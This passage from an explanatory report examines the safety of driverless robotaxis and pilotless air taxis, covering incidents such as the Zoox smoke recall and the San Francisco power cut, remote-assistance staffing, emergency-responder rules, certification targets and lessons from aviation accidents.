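Most of this evidence comes from investigators whom Cruise paid. Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman recommends assuming that the law firm's and Exponent's reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The admission about an alert driver is therefore more credible, since it did not help the company, while claims that the first impact was unavoidable call for more caution.

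Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and reported that, with an update, the robotaxi would have stayed still. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) states that Cruise had ceased operations by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025. Other developers still have to decide how their cars should behave after a collision. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency is updating its guidance for the first time since 2017, and post-crash behaviour is one of the subjects covered.

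### Heavy smoke in Las Vegas

A car may also fail to notice that it has left its operational design domain. Zoox's ban on driving in heavy smoke, for example, works only if the car recognizes the smoke. According to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into smoke at an active fire scene in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that no cones closed off the scene. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and the firefighters put out cones.

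Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other event like it, but the company recalled the software in all 105 cars it had on public roads. It left the cause blank on the form, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sensors failed to register the smoke or the software failed to treat it as a reason to stop. Better sensors would help only in the first case. A week before the recall became public, the head of NHTSA had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

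Zoox updated the software by 15 July and in the meantime strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. If staff learn of a fire from the emergency services and route cars around it, this protection works even when a car's sensors and software both miss the smoke, so it is more independent of them than another camera would be. It cannot help a car that reaches a fire before anyone has reported it.

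## Arranging help from remote staff and emergency responders

After the Zoox car drove into smoke in Las Vegas, a remote employee guided it as it reversed out. The most detailed account of such staff dates from early 2026, when seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compared its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its staff join only when a car requests help.

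### From the car's question to the car's check

According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a request normally goes through five steps.

1. The ADS meets something ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes even though it could confidently proceed without help.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
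4. The ADS compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the ADS keeps driving in the meantime. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. In one example Waymo published, a car waited before following a path from an agent because a cyclist was about to enter it.

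The check in the fourth step works well for cyclists because the sensors can detect them whatever the agent says. It is weaker when the car needs help interpreting what it has detected. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. A car that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation. This case shows that the check can miss agents' mistakes, though one case doesn't show how often agents make them.

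### Why delay matters more in remote driving

A remote driver sees the road after a short delay, and the driver's commands also take time to reach the car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 m during a total delay of 0.3 seconds, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Senator Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of this length can make remote driving dangerous.

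Tesla reduces the effect of delay by limiting speed. Its remote operators may drive a car only after every other measure has failed, starting from a standstill or close to it, and at no more than 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels 1.3 m during a 0.3-second delay. Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it from a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

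Delay matters much less in remote assistance than in remote driving. Waymo's messages typically take 0.15 seconds one way between a car and its US centres, and 0.25 seconds between a car and its centres abroad. An agent abroad therefore adds about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, and the whole exchange lasts several seconds. Markey's office treats the difference as a safety risk, though it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The wait for a free agent can be far longer than either of these delays.

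### What the companies disclosed

The next table combines the companies' letters with answers they later gave to the senator's staff.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 0.10–0.14 s; 0.5 s at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 0.3 s from the car, 0.08 s back | No |
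| Nuro | United States | 0.2 s | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 0.33 s at worst | Not by its remote assistants |

Waymo was the only company to give a staff number. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Agents in the United States handle more complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police.

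Training and working hours vary widely. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, and May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argued that the details were trade secrets, and that the raw number would be a poor guide to how its system works because most requests are resolved without an agent. The second argument is reasonable, but Waymo could address it by publishing a count of only the requests that agents answered.

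### Zoox's TeleGuidance staff

Zoox calls its remote assistants TeleGuidance tacticians. They can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see what the car is about to do. Zoox told regulators in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that it runs this service itself and keeps direct control of its fleet.

In reply, NHTSA (2025) granted an exemption that covered free public rides until August 2026 and gave the tacticians a duty that Waymo's agents do not have. Whenever cars were running, a trained assistant had to be on duty, "at all times" attentive and ready to make each car stop, stay stopped or pull over. Yet Zoox told Markey that its tacticians are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Both statements can be true if tacticians monitor the whole fleet and study one car closely only when it needs them. But watching many cars for the rare one that must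 stop resembles the task on which Mackworth's observers got worse within half an hour.

NHTSA allowed remote driving only for recovering or repositioning a car and for other short field operations. Zoox calls this "Rovebot operation". Field staff who could drive a car remotely had to be available to travel to any car. These conditions are consistent with Zoox's claim that its tacticians never drive.

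Zoox also had to send NHTSA a monthly list of events that included unplanned advice from remote assistants and any loss of connection longer than 15 seconds. The agency should therefore have something close to the request rate that Zoox withheld from the senator.

### Attention and workload at a distance

Experiments on automation suggest that remote staff are well suited to deciding whether a stationary car may drive round a parked van, but much less suited to noticing a danger that the car has not reported. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, losing track of a task slowed people's decisions. A remote assistant starts with no knowledge of the trip and cannot feel the car move. Motional's agents also cannot hear or see inside the cabin.

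Answering a queue of questions keeps remote staff active, so they should get less bored than people who only watch, but the work can also overload them. Waymo tries to prevent this by keeping exchanges short and letting tired agents log out. Its system then gives their tasks to other agents, which works only while those agents have time to spare. Neither Endsley and Kiris nor Mackworth tested remote assistants, so their results cannot show how many cars one person can safely support. To find out, an operator would have to measure wrong answers as well as speed, at the request rates its staff face on their busiest days.

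### How many people a fleet needs

The amount of work is the number of requests an hour multiplied by the time each one takes. Imagine a city with 1,000 robotaxis, each of which needs one answer an hour, and agents who take 30 seconds to give it. The work is

1,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 8.3

so on average 8.3 agents are busy. Nine agents could just keep up, but requests come in clusters. If they arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard formula for telephone queues gives an average wait of about 34 seconds with nine agents and 1.4 seconds with twelve. The company hires twelve, or one for every 83 cars.

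Then the power fails in part of the city. The 400 cars there meet a dark traffic signal every three minutes and request help each time, while the other 600 carry on as before. Handling all the requests would now take 72 agents, but the 12 on duty can give only 24 answers a minute. Even if they ignore the other 600 cars, each car in the dark area gets one answer every 17 minutes, so it drives for 3 minutes and then waits for 14.

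| Situation | Requests an hour | Agents needed to keep up | Agents on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 1,000 | 8.3 | 12 |
| Power cut, with a request at every dark signal | 8,600 | 72 | 12 |
| Power cut, with a request at one dark signal in ten | 1,400 | 11.7 | 12 |
| Power cut in one of ten such cities that share their staff | 17,600 | 147 | 120 |

Making the cars send fewer requests helps far more than hiring any realistic number of extra agents. Sharing agents between cities also helps, because a power cut rarely affects all the cities at once. The first two rows have the same ratio of cars to agents, so a regulator who asks only for that ratio cannot tell whether the company can handle an emergency.

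Waymo's published figures set a rough upper limit on how often its cars request help. Its cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February 2026, or 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. An agent who spent 30 seconds on each answer and never paused could give 120 answers in that hour. Waymo's staff could therefore have answered at most one request for every 2.8 miles, and the real rate must have been lower, because agents need some spare time between requests and also do other work.

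Zoox told the senator that it tracks how busy its tacticians are and, when necessary, calls in more staff, transfers work to another centre or offers fewer cars to riders. Offering fewer cars reduces new trips but doesn't help cars already waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had adopted these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and had not adapted them to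 the size of its current fleet. It eventually suspended service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

City officials accept that account of the cause but describe more serious effects. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews.

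The number of stalled cars is uncertain. KQED and SFCTA report more than 1,500 cars, whereas The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 "stoppages". A count of stoppages is more plausible than a count of separate cars, because one car could stall at several junctions and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across six cities two months later. Waymo says its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, while SFCTA says at least 63. Emergency crews moved two cars themselves.

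Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The worked example suggests that both contributed, since the software determined how many requests the staff received. The example also supports Waymo's claim that having agents in the Philippines made no difference, because the distance would add only a fraction of a second when cars stand for minutes. City supervisors doubted that claim at a hearing in March 2026.

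Smith also noticed in pictures of the scene that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer each car's request separately might release one at the back of a jam before the one in front of it. Waymo has since introduced a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. It has also updated its cars with information about power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and says it can now add staff more readily during major incidents.

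However, at the hearing Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the company could handle an earthquake. This is reasonable because an earthquake could also damage roads and phone networks, which a rule for dark traffic signals would not address.

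The next large disruption had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on the San Francisco waterfront for fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic afterwards and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Entrepreneur reports that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours. It also cites Waymo's claim that its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure excludes harm from blocked streets.

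### How police and fire crews deal with the car

A crew that finds a driverless car in its way has to identify it, stop it, keep it still and perhaps move it.

Emergency responders identify the car mostly through training and labels. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers. In a 2025 letter, NHTSA required Zoox to put a readable label on the outside of each car stating that the car was exempt from some federal safety standards. A firefighter can learn from the label that the vehicle is unusual, but a phone number would be more useful.

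To stop a moving car, police can follow it with lights and siren, as they would with a human driver, or call the company. Zoox's remote tacticians can then keep the car in place. If nobody answers, emergency crews can chock the wheels. If crews can safely move the car, they should do so before disconnecting its power, because the controls for moving it may need electricity, as the Cybercab's on-screen joystick does.

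Moving the car is the hardest part. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the March hearing that crews can ask Waymo's remote staff to move a stalled car, but they cannot always get through, and sometimes the staff cannot move it either. Firefighters then have to move the car themselves, and a Waymo has a steering wheel they can use. A Zoox car has none, so they need the company's field staff, a push or a tow truck. Being able to reach the company's staff therefore matters more when a car has no steering wheel.

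### California's rules since July 2026

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, a limit the legislature set in a 2024 law, before the power cut. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also announced that local emergency officials may send companies an electronic "geofencing directive" marking an area their cars must leave.

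Companies must update their plans for dealing with emergency crews every year and give crews access to any manual override system, according to Automotive Fleet. Inside Global Tech adds that the plans must explain how to remove the car from the road. Police may issue a notice when a car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute wait, and companies can meet it cheaply. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline during the power cut, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At ten minutes each, those calls would take about five hours of staff time. Crews in the street would make more calls, but a few staff who handle nothing else could probably cope. At the hearing, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the surge in requests from its cars, which suggests that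 it did not have separate staff for the hotline.

Clearing an area is harder. According to Automotive Fleet, the rule gives a company two minutes after receiving the directive to tell its cars to leave, but a car boxed in by traffic cannot leave. The directive also does little to help the first ambulance if it arrives before officials have marked the area. The day before the March hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

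The July rules did not satisfy San Francisco's mayor. After the fireworks, he asked the state for new standards, including proof that the cars can handle large crowds and unusual traffic patterns, KQED reports. At the federal level, Markey plans a bill that would set standards for remote staff, and NHTSA's review of its guidance covers remote assistance and dealings with emergency crews.

### A human fallback or a service for stranded cars?

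All seven companies say their vehicles can drive safely without remote help. Motional, Waymo and Zoox say their cars can pull over or stop by themselves if the connection fails. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers a request. If these descriptions are accurate, the ADS, not remote staff, serves as the fallback by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Remote staff would make a poor fallback in any failure that requires a response within seconds, as in the Cruise crash.

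Remote staff can also create danger. In the school bus case, an assistant's mistake led a car to break a law that protects children. An assessor should therefore treat an assistant's answer as a possible hazard wherever it can send a car past a signal or into someone's path, and ask the company how often its assistants are wrong.

The power cut also casts doubt on the claim that a car can safely do without an answer from remote staff. The city reported no injuries caused by the waiting cars, but an ambulance lost 40 minutes. A stop that is acceptable for one car can be dangerous when hundreds of cars stop on the same evening.

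A company could test how much its cars depend on remote staff by simulating a busy city, leaving every request for help unanswered for an hour, and recording where the cars end up. If nearly all of them reach the kerb or finish their trips, the staff are helpful but not essential to keeping the streets clear. If many stop in traffic lanes, the staff are essential, and the company should show that it has enough of them for its worst hour.

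## Designing a passenger aircraft with no cockpit

When remote staff don't answer, a robotaxi can usually wait where it is, even if it blocks the street. An aircraft has to keep flying while it waits, which drains the battery. Africanews reports that EHang's EH216-S covers roughly 30 km on a charge at up to 120 km/h, so a full battery lasts about 15 minutes at top speed. Any failure in the air therefore has to end in a controlled landing, and the parts that survive the failure must keep working until the aircraft is down.

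### Two aircraft without flight controls

Wisk's Generation 6 takes off like a helicopter and then flies on a wing. It has no joystick or pedals, and its software can only follow fixed procedures, according to New Atlas' *Zero-pilot eVTOL pushes to achieve feat never done before*. EHang's aircraft is more like a large drone. ETV Bharat's *Japan: Passenger Rides Pilotless Air Taxi In Demonstration Flight* (2026) describes 16 propellers in pairs on eight arms, driven by 16 motors. The aircraft has no wing, so its propellers must provide lift for the whole flight.

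| | Wisk Generation 6 | EHang EH216-S |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Up to 4 | Up to 2 |
| Lift | A wing and 12 rotors, six of which also push the aircraft forward | 16 propellers |
| Speed | 222 km/h in cruise | Up to 120 km/h |
| Trip length | 56 to 111 km in the company's plans | About 30 km on a charge |
| Route | Chosen from stored routes | Programmed before the flight |
| Person on the ground | Can change route, heading and height, but cannot fly by hand | Can take over and land it, by an older company account |

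Boeing and Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023) gives the fullest account of how such an aircraft would behave. It is a plan for services between 2028 and 2032, and the certified aircraft may differ from it. The aircraft would keep itself stable, and nobody on the ground could interfere with that. In an emergency it would select a response from a fixed set, and the supervisor could overrule the choice.

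Before each flight, a fleet manager and planning software work out a complete path, including expected energy use and places where the aircraft could land early. The supervisor reviews this plan and accepts or rejects it. Accepting it makes the supervisor legally responsible for the flight. Air traffic control clears the route, and the supervisor authorizes an automatic take-off. During the flight, the supervisor can switch the aircraft to another stored route or command a heading and height, much as a pilot does with an autopilot.

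Butterworth-Hayes, in *Wisk Aero's latest ConOps*, objects that the plan leaves the human's role as ultimate backup unclear because it does not specify which incidents require the supervisor to step in. The criticism is fair. The plan lists the supervisor's commands in some detail, but a person who has authority and no instructions about when to use it may hesitate or interfere needlessly. EHang gives its control centre more power. In a company paper that Butterworth-Hayes cites, the centre takes over the aircraft after an incident and lands it at the nearest site.

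Passengers in Wisk's aircraft would have a help button that connects them to staff on the ground and can also start an emergency procedure, for instance when somebody has a heart attack. Pressing it by mistake could send an aircraft with no fault to the wrong landing site, so the designer has to weigh the button's benefits against this risk, as with a passenger brake in a robotaxi. It is less clear what a passenger in the EH216-S can do.

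### How far the two programmes have got

Daleo's *Boeing’s Wisk Self-Flying Air Taxi Makes First Flight* reports that Wisk's aircraft only hovered and moved forward a little on its first flight in December 2025. Wisk (2026) announced the first flight of a second aircraft on 4 May. That aircraft hovered and performed "chirps", control movements that engineers use to measure how an aircraft responds. Wisk had not yet tested the change from hovering to flying on the wing, which every passenger trip would require. Daleo reports that the company wants to start commercial service before 2030.

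Wisk's chief financial officer told Congress that the company's aircraft would at first fly only set routes to set destinations (*Written Testimony of Tyler Painter*, 2025).

EHang has its Chinese certificates and is extending its trials. 陈 (2026) reports in *Testbetrieb für Passagierflüge in geringer Flughöhe tritt in Hefei in eine entscheidende* that the operator in Hefei is starting with sightseeing flights and plans to add commuting and rescue work. EHang (2026) announced public flights in Hong Kong in August, again on programmed routes, and a demonstration in Colombo followed on 11 November. Fixed routes make design much easier because engineers can survey every possible landing site along them in advance.

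### Avoiding traffic and talking to controllers

Pilots must by law watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them. With no pilot aboard, a detect-and-avoid system has to do this. Sensors locate nearby aircraft, and software predicts whether any will come too close. The system can warn the supervisor, but if a collision threatens, the aircraft manoeuvres without waiting for approval. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 120 knots (222 km/h), close a gap of one nautical mile in 15 seconds, so waiting for a person would be unwise. After the manoeuvre, the aircraft returns to its route by itself or when the supervisor tells it to.

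Boeing and Wisk leave open whether the sensors sit on the aircraft or on the ground. A radar on board adds weight and uses power, and many radars near a busy airport could crowd the radio frequencies. Ground sensors avoid both problems, but their data must reach the aircraft by radio. If those data travel over the supervisor's link, a single radio failure cuts the aircraft off from both the supervisor and the traffic data. An assessor should therefore ask what the aircraft can detect with its own equipment.

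The supervisor, not the aircraft, talks to air traffic controllers, and may do so over a ground network or through the aircraft's own radio. Using the aircraft's radio adds a delay and stops working if the link to the aircraft fails. Operators would keep these conversations short by agreeing routes and procedures with controllers in advance. Even so, a supervisor with three aircraft might hear from more than one controller at once. Boeing and Wisk suggest a single button that acknowledges an instruction and carries it out, if tests show this is safe.

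### When the link is lost

Suppose that a Wisk aircraft loses contact with its supervisor shortly after take-off. Boeing and Wisk's plan has the following steps.

1. The aircraft tries to reconnect and keeps flying the route that controllers last cleared.
2. If it cannot reconnect, it sets its transponder, the device that identifies it on controllers' screens, to 7400, the code for a lost link.
3. The supervisor contacts the controllers by another means and confirms what the aircraft is doing.
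4. The controllers start their own lost-link procedure, and landing sites along the route stand ready.
5. The aircraft lands automatically.

The supervisor cannot override anything during this time, which could last nearly half an hour on a trip of 60 nautical miles at 120 knots. The aircraft alone decides how to avoid other traffic and whether a further fault calls for an early landing.

An aircraft that loses its link helps other air traffic most by continuing its flight, because controllers know where it will go and can keep others out of the way. Turning back or circling would surprise them. Boeing and Wisk say that a lost link does not threaten anyone's life. This is plausible if nothing else goes wrong before the landing, so tests should combine a lost link with other failures.

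EHang's remote takeover also needs a working radio link, so a regulator assessing the EH216-S would want to see the aircraft handle an incident with its radio switched off.

### When the landing site is blocked

Now suppose that the link works, but another aircraft has broken down on the landing pad. Electric aircraft can hover only briefly, so operators reserve a pad before departure, but a reservation doesn't help if the pad is blocked. The landing site's manager withholds permission to land, and the supervisor decides whether to hold the aircraft, slow it down so that it arrives later, or send it elsewhere.

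The aircraft's part is to know where else it can go. It continually compares the energy left in its battery with the energy it needs to reach each alternative, and it diverts by itself if it can no longer reach its destination safely. The plan describes these types of site:

- another air taxi station with room to spare, which is best for the passengers;
- an emergency site beside the route, with navigation aids and sensors that check whether it is clear;
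- a surveyed open space where people are unlikely to be, such as a golf course.

If an obstacle appears late in the landing, such as a person walking onto the pad, there is no time for discussion, so the aircraft has a landing hazard system to detect the obstacle and change course. As with traffic, though, the sensors may be on the ground. An aircraft that has lost its link could then descend towards a blocked pad with no way to detect the obstacle. Downward-looking sensors on the aircraft would let it detect obstacles without the link.

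A blocked landing site is also harder to manage when several aircraft need it at once. If fog closes a city's main station while ten aircraft are on their way, an alternative with two pads is not enough. The plan asks station managers to leave room in their schedules for diversions, which means giving up paying flights on ordinary days.

### When a battery or motor fails

A weak battery is more dangerous during landing than during cruise. Hovering takes much more power than flying on a wing, so a Wisk aircraft needs the most power at the end of the flight, when its battery charge is lowest. Its software therefore has to predict early whether the battery can support the final hover and, if it cannot, choose a closer landing site. The software starts the diversion itself and informs the supervisor, who can overrule it while the communication link is working.

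The loss of one motor should be survivable in both aircraft, but the remaining motors need power in reserve. On the EH216-S, suppose that one propeller stops and the other on the same arm makes up all the missing lift. It now lifts twice as much. By the standard theory of hovering, the power it needs rises by

2^1.5 = 2.8

times, ignoring the effect of each propeller on the air that reaches the other. The flight computer can ease the load by adjusting the other arms, as long as the aircraft stays level. All of this must happen within a fraction of a second, which is why Boeing and Wisk leave it entirely to the aircraft.

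If all its motors stop while its wing is supporting it, a Wisk aircraft could glide, though it would need a long open strip to land on. The EH216-S has no wing and cannot glide, so anything that disables several motors at once, such as a fault in shared wiring, is especially dangerous.

Safety and cost conflict most directly over energy reserves. Boeing and Wisk argue that close monitoring of the battery would let aircraft carry less spare energy than today's instrument flight rules require, with equal safety. Monitoring reduces uncertainty about how much energy is left, but a landing site can still close unexpectedly, and a smaller reserve leaves fewer other sites within reach. A regulator should accept the argument only for routes with plenty of alternative landing sites.

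### One catastrophe in a billion hours

For large airliners, American and European regulators expect each type of catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from an old estimate that airliners had a serious accident about once in a million hours, and that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. That makes one in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, which gives each of them

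1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

An aircraft that only just met the target for all 100 would have a catastrophe about once in 10 million hours, not once in a billion.

The target failure rate varies among smaller aircraft. American guidance for small aeroplanes accepts one failure in a million hours for the simplest single-engine types. European rules for small vertical take-off aircraft apply the airliner figure to those that carry paying passengers or fly over cities. New Atlas reports that Wisk is aiming for one in a billion, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must judge whether its design achieves this. China's regulator has certified EHang's EH216-S, but the certificate alone does not show what failure rate the regulator accepted.

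Leaving out the cockpit makes safety targets harder to meet. Engineers may class a failure as less than catastrophic because they expect the crew to deal with it. If an airliner's autopilot disconnects, for example, a pilot flies by hand. In an aircraft that nobody can fly by hand, losing automatic control is catastrophic, so that function has to meet the strictest target.

Flight tests cannot show that an aircraft meets its target catastrophe rate. If an aircraft flies for *n* hours without a catastrophe, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The table applies this bound to several targets.

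| Target: no more than once in | Flying needed without a catastrophe | Time for 100 aircraft that never land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 3.4 years |
| 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 34 years |
| 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 340 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

Xinhua reports nearly 100,000 flights by the EH216-S. If each lasted ten minutes, they would total under 17,000 hours. Even if none ended in a catastrophe, that would only show a catastrophe rate below about one in 5,600 hours. Earlier hours may also no longer count as evidence after a major software change.

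Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on analysis of how each part can fail, backed by tests of separate parts. The resulting estimate covers only the failures that somebody thought of. As with cars, it mostly leaves out the risk that software will misjudge an unusual situation, which may be the larger danger for an aircraft without a pilot.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots use a simple estimate for the number of machines that one person can handle:

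1 + (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes)

If a hypothetical aircraft needs 2 minutes of attention after every 10 minutes alone, one person could look after six of them. This estimate is generous because it assumes no two aircraft need attention at the same time. An aircraft in an emergency needs constant attention, so the person handling it could not look after any others.

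Wisk plans for each supervisor to oversee up to three aircraft. In its July simulation with NASA, supervisors talked to air traffic controllers during both routine flights and emergencies, according to Wisk (2026). The teams measured how quickly people replied, how long tasks were delayed, how well supervisors understood the situation, and how hard they felt they were working. Wisk says that the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of the ratio, but its announcement gives none of the measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how easily the supervisors coped. Besides its interest in safety, NASA sees remote supervision as a possible answer to rising costs and a limited supply of pilots, Ryan reports.

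Boeing and Wisk are more cautious in their own plan. They treat three aircraft per supervisor as a ceiling that depends on further studies and the regulator's approval, and they accept that some operations may need a supervisor for each aircraft. They also acknowledge that people are poor at simple monitoring, as Mackworth's clock test showed, so they rely on software to alert the supervisor when an aircraft strays from its flight plan. This solves only part of the problem, because the supervisor may still know little about the flight when the alert comes.

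When one aircraft needs a supervisor's full attention, colleagues take over the others. If ten people in a centre each supervise three aircraft, one emergency leaves nine people with 29 aircraft, so two of them must take a fourth. A storm that disrupted several flights would overload all the supervisors, much as the power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's staff. The centre therefore needs spare supervisors on duty.

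In September 2026 Joby, another air taxi developer, sent an automated Cessna 3,199 miles across the United States, according to New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*. The safety pilot aboard never touched the controls, and ground teams watched by satellite from up to 2,323 miles away. The flight is good evidence that people can supervise an aircraft from a great distance. It doesn't show that one person can supervise several aircraft, as Wisk intends, because several people supervised this one.

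### What Garmin Autoland shows

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for small piloted aircraft. If the pilot cannot fly, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses a runway, broadcasts automated radio messages, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop.

Garmin's Autoland handled its first real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure and Autoland activated itself, according to the operator's chief executive, cited in Daleo's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. It dated from 1984 and had received the system ten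 months earlier, according to King Air Magazine.

Most of these details come from the operator and Garmin. The FAA also said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The NTSB was at first still deciding whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

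The King Air B200's landing under Garmin Autoland shows that automation can land an ordinary aircraft safely outside a test, even one that is 40 years old. It is weaker evidence for cases where pilots are incapacitated, because these two were conscious and could have switched the system off. Thurber (2025) reports in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* that the operator thanked airport staff and controllers for their help. An air taxi cannot expect emergency handling each time it lands, and it would land on a small pad, not a runway.

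Autoland also has a much easier reliability target because it is a backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot becomes unable to fly once in 100,000 hours and that Autoland fails on one landing in 1,000. Together, these would cause a crash once in 100 million hours. An aircraft with no cockpit lands automatically on every flight, so with the same failure rate and half-hour flights, it would fail to land safely about once in 500 hours.

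## Deciding whether a pilot must be aboard

A pilot can save an aircraft whose automation has failed, but can also crash one that was working properly. Whether a passenger aircraft needs a pilot therefore depends on which happens more often, and on how often software could make the same rescue by itself.

### Four accidents

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the French investigators, the BEA, blamed both the ice and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The slides presenting the BEA's *Final Report* (2012) add that the crew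 never connected the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for them. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

The pilots turned a temporary fault into a crash, but only after the automation had disengaged. An aircraft with no pilot cannot hand over control, so its designers would have to give it a way to fly without reliable airspeed readings. Holding pitch and engine power steady until the ice cleared, much as the crew's procedure required, would probably have been enough.

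Automation caused the danger in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. In each, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Pilots could stop MCAS from moving the tail by using two cut-out switches, but they first had to recognize the fault among several conflicting warnings, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, used the switches with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. With the same software and nobody aboard, the aircraft would probably have crashed that day.

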